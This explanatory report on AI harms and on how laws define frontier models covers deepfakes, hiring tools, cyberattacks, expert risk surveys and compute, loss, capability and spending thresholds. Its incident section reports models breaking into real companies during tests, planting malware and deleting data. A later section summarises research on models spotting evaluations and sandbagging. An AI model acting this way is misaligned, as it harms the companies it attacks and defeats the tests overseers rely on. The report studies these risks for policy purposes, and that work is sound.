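Sexual deepfakes are the easiest case for legal rules. The victims did not consent, banning the apps that make them would lose almost nothing of value, and earlier EU law had a gap that even supporters of existing law could see. The only argument against giving them priority is severity, because someone who ranked harms purely by the number of lives at stake would deal with them last.

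The severity of harm from hiring tools is easy to underestimate. A tool can do more damage than a prejudiced manager because it can repeat the same mistake at many employers. Suppose 20 employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If they make their mistakes independently, at least one will almost certainly judge her fairly. If all 20 use the same tool and it makes the same mistake every time, there is a 30% chance that all of them will reject her.

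The dispute over hiring tools is mainly about whether existing law is enough. Both sides know that discrimination law covers software and that a rejected applicant seldom learns how the software ranked her. People who would rely on existing law give more weight to her right to challenge discrimination, while people who want new duties give more weight to her poor chance of using that right. The number of applicants who win such cases would be useful evidence, but people would still have to decide how many wins would show that existing law is enough.

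Attacks on infrastructure are the hardest case because the people who could prevent the harm are not the ones who suffer most from it. A patient on the operating table depends on the hospital to install its software updates on time. If the hospital is careless, a rule could bind the hospital, the company that sold it insecure software, or the developer of the model that found the security flaw. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause. Such a rule would apply however the attacker found the flaw, so it could help even if AI turned out to matter less than people fear.

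### What scientists agree on about severe harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest review of the evidence. Bengio chaired it, Casper and Kapoor helped write it, and Hinton, Russell, Narayanan and Acemoglu were among its senior advisers, so people who want quite different laws worked on the same account of the facts. They may not agree with every sentence, and the report recommends no policies.

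It covers research published before December 2025, and its findings on severe harm are mixed:

- Criminals and groups linked to governments already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.
- Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Researchers still find it hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, hold people back.
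- In experiments, text written by AI can change people's beliefs as effectively as text written by humans. Real manipulation campaigns have used it, but not yet widely.
- Existing systems were not capable enough to escape human control for good, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working on their own.

The review describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Supporters of bans and people who want evidence first can both accept this, but they disagree about which mistake is worse. The answer depends on how easily each mistake can be reversed. The harm from a pandemic can't be undone, while a legislature can repeal a bad rule, although it often doesn't.

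### Models that broke into real companies

The incidents of 2026 show how late the evidence can arrive. In January, a month before the review came out, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems during a security test, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies' servers during a test by the security firm Irregular. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says that Google confirmed the incident only in September and that Gemini reportedly took no information.

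OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). But Claude and Gemini had already broken into real systems without the public knowing. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing.

Anthropic has published a detailed assessment of four incidents involving its own models. In the one that worries the company most, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public library that programmers around the world use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the invented target in its exercise, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside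 accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could reach was a simulation. It changed its mind after investigating further. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and added clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did or had any goal beyond the exercise. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

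Such incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others as serious. But that may be because the circumstances were unusual, and a model in those circumstances may be quite likely to misbehave. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Mythos 5 would do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models would about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after writing that the setting was simulated, which was true, so they might behave better on the real internet.

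LeCun blames leaky test environments, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a fifth case that his explanation does not fit. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

These events are good evidence that a capable model with too much access may do expensive damage, and that its developer may not find out for months. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because a model that breaks into a company to finish an exercise may have no goal beyond that exercise. People most concerned with the severity of a harm will treat the events as a warning, while those more concerned with its probability will notice how little damage the companies have reported.

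### The rise in attacks by people

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, but it gave no figures (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, British officials had warned that AI was finding software flaws much faster but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements may refer to different things. They also suggest that the situation was changing quickly or that reports were slow to reach the officials responsible.

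Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. It received 303 in all of September, about 10 a day, and fewer than 200 a month from April to June. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the breaches as probably the work of AI tools, but the figures don't measure AI's role. A single attack on a cloud provider can lead dozens of its customers to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less than the number of reports.

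The same regulator's data show that breaches since April had exposed the records of about 260 million people, roughly twice Japan's population. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) explains that the total counts many people more than once. But the total also leaves out financial and telecommunications companies, so the true scale could be larger.

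On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI did not say which US agencies they had targeted. Attacks on infrastructure are therefore no longer hypothetical. But the Japanese figures count stolen data, which is much less serious than a failed power grid. The more serious harm is only a forecast. The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

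The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If hospitals can stop the attacks by updating software and checking logins, a rule requiring them to do so is more promising than a rule about models. Britain is already spending £70 million on a centre that will look for weak points in infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million on the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

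Supporters of limits can point out that, in the same statement, the NCSC lists cheap, capable open models among the reasons attacks have become faster and less expensive. Hospitals have had years to adopt good practice, and many still haven't. The two sides accept the same facts about the attacks but disagree about what would work. Narayanan and Kapoor consider what would work if organisations adopted good practice, whereas their opponents take into account that many don't.

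### Why experts give such different odds

There are no past cases of human extinction from which to estimate its probability, so people often turn to surveys. The largest survey of AI experts, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected answers in 2023 from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those invited. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5%, and their mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

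The answers depend partly on the wording. Other researchers in the survey answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by an inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. A narrow event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so many of these figures must be rough impressions.

They also depend on who answers. If the 85% who did not reply would have averaged 1%, the mean for everyone invited would be only about 3%. They might equally have given higher answers than those who replied. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of how self-selection can affect the mean. The audience at a Harvard event about AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before it began. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than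 most.

The survey is good evidence that serious worry is common among AI researchers, so sceptics are wrong to call the danger a fringe belief. But the survey does not measure the risk itself, and a law that treated the 5% as a measured rate would be poorly founded.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines the causes of this spread through a survey of 111 AI experts. They tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that people may not be able to control. Many knew little about AI safety research. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek some of the same things, such as money, computing power and protection from being switched off. Those who knew least about such ideas were the least worried.

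This could mean that some experts are calm because they haven't heard the arguments, or that people who are already worried read more about the subject. In the second case, their greater knowledge would not be evidence that they are right, just as astrologers' knowledge of astrology is not evidence for horoscopes. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish these explanations. A better test would take a group of unfamiliar experts, give a random half of them the main arguments on both sides, and compare the two halves' estimates some months later.

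Well-informed people would still disagree, because the estimate combines several uncertain guesses. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will build systems able to overpower humanity, a 40% chance that such a system would try, and a 50% chance that nobody would stop it. Multiplying these gives her an estimate of 10%. Another expert who says 30%, 10% and 20% gets 0.6%. None of these guesses is outlandish, but the two estimates differ by a factor of almost 17.

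### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it, but many researchers who study present harms share the editors' concern. They fear that dramatic stories about the future take attention that deepfake victims and rejected job applicants need.

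Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, or how likely and how serious those harms would be.

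The stories about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But readers did not consistently become less worried about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they became slightly more worried. In all groups of the third and largest experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

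One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, chance would produce three or four false positives at the usual 5% threshold. After they corrected for this, the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Chance is therefore the most likely explanation, though a small effect remains possible.

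The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes readers worry less about deepfakes, but they cannot show that lawmakers behave in the same way. Legislatures have limited time. If a committee has 30 days of hearings a year and spends 10 of them on extinction, it has 20 left for everything else, even if its members care about deepfakes as much as ever. Brief exposure to five news items also differs from years of meetings with lobbyists. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction and treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

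Critics have suggested other ways the distraction might work. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment, and the excitement draws attention away from the harm that existing products do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a simpler explanation for the link between extinction talk and investment, which is that ChatGPT impressed people, and this both attracted investors and made some researchers more afraid. In another version, technology executives talk about distant dangers while resisting rules on their current products. That could happen, but executives can resist rules without mentioning extinction.

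Institutions have so far given no clear answer. The 2025 edition of the international review covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI. Its editors wanted to complement other work, including that of a new UN scientific panel. That division of labour is sensible only if the panel covers the dropped subjects well. EU lawmakers banned nudification apps in the same amendment that postponed the duties on hiring tools, and the official reasons for that delay had nothing to do with the risk of human extinction.

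Researchers could test whether warnings about extinction draw legislators away from bias and deepfakes by counting the hearings, staff and money given to each. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Researchers could compare how much time legislatures gave to bias and deepfakes before and after the statement, and check whether that time fell most where politicians took the statement most seriously. They would need to account for the release of ChatGPT only six months earlier, which raised interest in every kind of AI harm.

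### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Better records could settle much of the argument about present harms. The Center for Countering Digital Hate could repeat its January sample of Grok's images now that the EU's ban is in force, this time checking how many show identifiable people who did not consent. When the duties on hiring tools begin in December 2027, researchers could compare shortlists from those tools with shortlists from similar tools in countries without such duties. If neither rule made much difference, supporters would have to reconsider whether the rules work, however strongly they felt about consent.

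For attacks on infrastructure, Japan's regulator could use the breach report form to ask companies whether investigators found signs of AI tools and whether an available update would have prevented the attack. The answers would often be uncertain, since an AI agent and a fast human can leave similar traces. But a few thousand uncertain answers would be better evidence than a general impression that AI must be involved.

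The probability of extinction is harder to settle, because conclusive evidence would come too late to act on. Governments can watch for warning signs instead. Independent evaluators could put each new model in situations like those of the 2026 incidents and publish how often it does serious harm. The case for worrying about extinction would weaken if that rate fell close to zero as models became more capable, and strengthen if it stayed at 30% or rose. Because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, a low rate would be weaker evidence than a high one.

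Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same estimates. Suppose a government can enforce only one of two rules. The first would stop chatbots from giving dangerous medical advice and certainly save 400 lives. The second would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 0.1% to 0.05%. The second rule saves 500 lives on average, but has a 99.95% chance of saving nobody.

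People who want to save as many lives as possible on average will choose the rule against the disaster, while those who think a government owes more to people it is sure to help will choose the rule on medical advice. Someone who thinks a million deaths at once are worse than a million separate ones, because they could also destroy a society, might prefer to prevent the disaster even if the medical rule saved 600. Some people also care about consent, and would spend more to protect a woman from a stranger's fake image of her than to protect an investor from a risk he chose, even if both suffered equally. Research on AI cannot show which of these people is right, but it can show how often they have to choose. For example, they may not have to choose between a ban on nudification apps and a safety test for frontier models, because the two need different inspectors and mostly bind different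 companies.

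## How a law can identify the models it should cover

A law that requires safety tests for frontier models has to define "frontier model" before it can bind anyone. A company planning a new model needs to know in advance whether the rules will apply, and a court needs something it can check, so "one of the most capable models at the time" is a poor legal definition, even though it is a fair description. Legislators have mostly chosen to measure the amount of computation a company uses to train the model.

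### Why laws count operations

A company must buy or rent chips before it trains a model, so it knows roughly how much compute the training will use months before anyone can test the model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that outsiders can detect large training runs by their electricity use, that governments can restrict access to the chips, and that a single number can express the total compute used. Data and algorithms are much harder to monitor because anyone can copy them.

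A high threshold also exempts small developers without anyone having to examine them. An H100 chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁵ operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, which cost about $11 million at $2 an hour. At the same rate, 10²⁶ operations cost about $110 million, which few universities or start-ups could spend on one model.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

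California, New York and Illinois set their training-compute thresholds at 10²⁶ operations in the disclosure laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's law requires every developer of a model above the threshold to publish a report when it releases the model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks.

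### A worked estimate

A simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute for a language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each token, the model multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per weight.

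Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but only 38% of the American one, so the model's developer would have extra duties in the EU but none under the state laws.

Anyone who knows N and D can do this calculation quickly, but companies often keep both secret. Ansari points out that the EU, American and British arrangements all rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Chip tracking could eventually provide such a check.

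### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, such as by choosing better data or improving a model's design. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model as capable as Llama 3.1 405B would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations a year later, below both thresholds. After two years it would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴, close to the level above which Scher and colleagues at MIRI would forbid training.

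The sixfold figure is uncertain, but a lower rate would only delay the problem. If efficiency improved threefold a year, training the model would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, still above the EU's threshold, and 4.2 × 10²⁴ after two, below it.

Meanwhile, by Ansari's account, the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more companies, while it misses more and more models of any given ability. No single adjustment fixes both problems. Ansari mentions a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ operations and review it regularly. That would exempt developers who are no longer near the frontier, but it would also exempt any efficient model that needed only 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold but gives no formula for doing so.

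The venture capitalist David Sacks complained in October 2026 that a federal bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). His concern is reasonable if compute is the only test, because a well-funded start-up can afford the $11 million needed to reach that threshold, and chips keep getting cheaper. But the proposal Anthropic published in June also required a company to have $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending. If the bill keeps that requirement, it will cover very few start-ups.

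### A poor measure or a useful filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model from 2023 that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and Llama about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as many. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her position as the view that compute and risk have no stable relationship.

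People who defend thresholds accept much of this. They propose using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then using other evidence to decide what the developer must do. Airport guards use metal detectors in a similar way to choose whom to search, even though a detector can't identify a hijacker and most of the people it stops are harmless.

A filter of this kind should be set low, because missing a dangerous model does far more harm than checking a safe one unnecessarily. Regulators also need a way to cover dangerous models that fall below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models, so the threshold there is defensible as a filter. California's law gives no one that power, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside it until legislators change the definition, even if tests show the model is dangerous. Hooker's criticism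 is therefore much stronger against California's law than against the AI Act. From 2027, California's technology department must review the definitions every year, but this helps only if the legislature acts on its advice.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also said public estimates of Anthropic's training compute were usually too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

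Nearly two years earlier, Anthropic had said, in a remark that Willison (2025) published, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Evidently, a model could be much bigger than Sonnet 3.7 and still fall below 10²⁶ FLOP.

The disclosure is the best evidence so far that a company can advance the state of the art while staying below the American threshold. Anthropic could release a Claude model below the threshold without the report that California requires for a larger one. It publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful company could legally choose not to.

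The state laws may still cover Anthropic, because "most" leaves room for exceptions and one model above the line is enough to make a company a frontier developer. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov thinks the exceptions probably include the Mythos and Fable models, the company's most capable. The disclosure also doesn't show whether the other models exceed the EU's threshold, since a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above that threshold but below the states'. If most outside estimates were too high, regulators can't rely on such estimates to catch a company that reports too little.

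backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute, because the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may soon fit in places nobody monitors. A training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations takes about three months on 7,500 H100 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts. An inspector could still find such a site, but it is much less conspicuous than a data centre with 100,000 chips. An agreement that watched only the giants would miss it. Scher's draft would not, because it requires registration above 16 chips, and the disclosure gives its authors a good argument for setting the limit so low.

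### Computing that happens after training

A model also uses compute each time someone runs it, and extra compute at that stage can substitute for training. The model can reason longer before it answers, or try a task many times and keep the best result. If a model breaks into a test network in 10% of its attempts, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰), with no change in its training compute.

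In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ operations of training takes only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer and makes repeated attempts. If the real effect is anywhere near that large, a developer could move a model from above the American threshold to well below the European one. Ansari notes that the AI Act's threshold, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all ignore the computing a model does when it is used.

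Legislators cannot easily fix this by adding together the computing used to train a model and the computing used to run it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If each of the 20 attempts above used a million tokens on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, together they would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of what training took. They would barely change the sum, even though they would raise the chance of a break-in from 10% to 88%.

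Counting the compute used to answer all users would not work either. After handling about 47 trillion tokens, the model would have used as much compute answering people as it did in training. A popular homework chatbot would cross a threshold based on total use sooner than a dangerous model with ten customers.

People can also make a model more capable by connecting it to tools, giving it a lasting memory, or fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples). California counts a developer's own fine-tuning towards its threshold but doesn't count tools. Ansari therefore proposes adding duties that apply while a model is in use. He examined 20 methods for monitoring or restricting use and found that 15 could build on technology that is already commercially available. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself.

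### Tests of what a model can do

A law could instead cover any model that can do certain dangerous things, however its developer trained it. This comes closest to what legislators care about. It would include a dangerous model that a small company trained efficiently, and leave out one that used 10²⁶ operations without gaining those abilities. But a developer cannot test a model before it exists, so it would find out whether the law applied only after training had begun. Testing cheaper early versions can give some warning.

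A model's test result also depends on how many tokens the tester lets it use. *More compute, more capability*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks could be solved only when the agent was allowed 10 million tokens or more. No model could finish a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million.

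AISI also estimated the longest hacking tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For the best models, this was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. If a law applied to any model that could reliably complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, the same model would be exempt when tested with the lower limit and covered when tested with the higher one, so its developer would have a good reason to choose the lower limit.

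A law can deal with part of this problem by specifying the budget or, as AISI recommends, by requiring a curve that shows how the score rises as the budget grows. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability. But AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a budget that was adequate when legislators chose it may soon be too small. On a medical benchmark, though, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computing helps most in areas where an agent can check its own work, which include hacking.

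Money does not solve the problem that models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have since got better at noticing when a setting looks fake or a temptation looks like a trap.

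A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave models arithmetic problems and let them find a document stating that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove their arithmetic ability. Several models then gave wrong answers to problems they could solve. The researchers had created the incentive to fail, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in practice. But a law that restricted models above a certain score would create a similar incentive.

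### Crash tests without the physics

Stanovsky and colleagues argued in January 2025 that better tests would not be enough. In their view, a test predicts later behaviour only if researchers have a causal theory for judging which future cases resemble those already tested. Physics provides such a theory for crash tests, and biology provides a less precise one for medicines. For example, doctors calculate many doses per kilogram of body weight. Because they know that weight affects how a drug works, they can test it on patients of different weights and apply the results to later patients of similar weight.

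Nobody knows which features of a request testers need to vary when they evaluate a chatbot. Deep learning models often rely on features that no tester would think to vary. Stanovsky and colleagues mention one model that tended to answer "yes" to any question containing "Do you see a", and another that labeled a text as contradicting the preceding text if it contained the word "cat". Publishing a model's design and training data would not reveal such shortcuts, because the developer did not put them there deliberately. The researchers think laws that call for "robust" and "standardized" evaluations overlook this problem.

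The argument against relying on tests supports the claim that a test cannot clear a model much better than it supports the claim that tests are useless. No theory is needed to conclude that a model that breaks into a copy of a hospital's network can break into at least some similar networks. But a model that fails 50 times may succeed on the next attempt, or when somebody words the request differently. A law can therefore safely use a high score to bring a model under its rules. Using a low score to exempt a model is much riskier, though regulators will have to accept some such evidence unless they want to cover every model.

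Stanovsky and colleagues would avoid the question by sorting uses by risk instead of sorting models. High-risk uses would need human approval, which would in effect rule out decisions by the model alone. Low-risk products would need only a warning about how they can fail. Without such a change, the researchers expect that regulation meant to prevent harm will only respond to it after it happens.

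The proposal needs no compute threshold or dangerous-capability test, and it suits a hospital or a welfare office. But it depends on people paying attention, and participants in Wilson's hiring experiment followed a biased AI up to 90% of the time. Approval is also difficult when an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, which leaves its supervisor 3.6 seconds for each. A rule on uses would have done little about the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models were taking a test at the time and no customer was using them.

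### How well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring models by a quantity that developers already track closely. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the methods used to build modern AI draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model does this, on text that it has not seen before. If a model gives probability p₁ to the first correct token, p₂ to the second and so on, its loss over n tokens is

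loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

If a language model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39. A lower loss means better predictions. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 4 here. On average, the model predicts these tokens as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they will not cross until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a set milestone. Legislators could also use loss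 to decide which models a law covers.

Unlike training compute, loss takes account of efficiency. If a developer reaches a loss of 0.76 with a sixth of the operations, the compute figure falls but the loss is the same. Kaplan, who criticises the proposal, still considers loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*).

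The published figures also suggest that progress has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a developer nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so legislators who chose 0.70 would have little time to prepare. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to measure with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks such an error is possible but unlikely.

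The first of Kaplan's three objections to using loss as a limit is that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable. After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This can greatly improve a model while its loss hardly changes. A law based on loss alone would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 the same. They had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and GPT-4o scored 127 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

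The second objection is that a company can make its loss look worse without making the finished model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be very capable. An auditor would notice that at once. A subtler cheat might give one correct token in every hundred a probability of one in a billion. That alone would raise a loss of 0.76 to about 0.96, close to GPT-3.5's, and a little more training could probably undo the damage. The paper proposes that auditors read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

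Kaplan's third objection is probably the most serious, because a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Cohen and his co-authors argued for a ban because of this stage of training, which rewards an agent for whatever works. Larsen and colleagues think existing models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then find ways to build still more capable systems without exceeding the limit.

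Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds. Progress would jump if someone stole the unused methods or a company applied them all at once when the limit ended. The researchers still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the limit would gain some time and other limits could follow.

In practice, losses are also hard to compare between companies. Each company measures loss on its own text and divides that text into tokens in its own way, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.76 at Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test texts. It would have to keep them secret, because a company that trained on them would get a misleading score. A lower loss generally goes with a more capable model, but nobody can predict which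 dangerous skill will appear at 0.70, so a legislature would have little basis for choosing that number over 0.72.

### Rules based on a company's size or spending

A law can also set its threshold by how much a company spends on building models, instead of measuring the models themselves, as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. Auditors already check company accounts, and a company can't get its spending below the threshold just by finding a more efficient way to train. Such a law would cover the Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as well as unreleased models.

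California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, uses both spending and compute to identify the developers it would cover. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and had trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ operations. The bill would cap the share of their computing power that these developers could use for that research. Because both conditions must hold, it would exempt a bank with a huge technology budget and a start-up with one large model.

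Spending rules can miss dangerous models that are cheap to train. At the prices above, the training run for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $42 million. If efficiency improved sixfold a year and chip prices stayed the same, an equally capable model would cost about $7 million a year later and $1.2 million the year after that. A company could build one while spending far less than $1 billion. Spending rules are therefore best suited to dangers that appear first at the frontier, and they become less useful once others can copy what the leaders have done.

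Companies could also divide their spending among subsidiaries or describe research as product development. Counting a group of companies as one, as California's existing law does for revenue, would deal with the first. The second is harder to stop because somebody has to decide which research counts as "frontier", which brings back much of the original problem of identifying what the law should cover.

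| Trigger | When a developer can know | What it misses | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient models, and computing during use | Better training methods |
| Capability tests | During or after training | Abilities that the tester fails to bring out | A small test budget |
| Pretraining loss | During or after pre-training | Gains from reinforcement learning | Deliberately poor predictions |
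| Company spending | From its budget and accounts | Dangerous models from small companies | Relabelled research |

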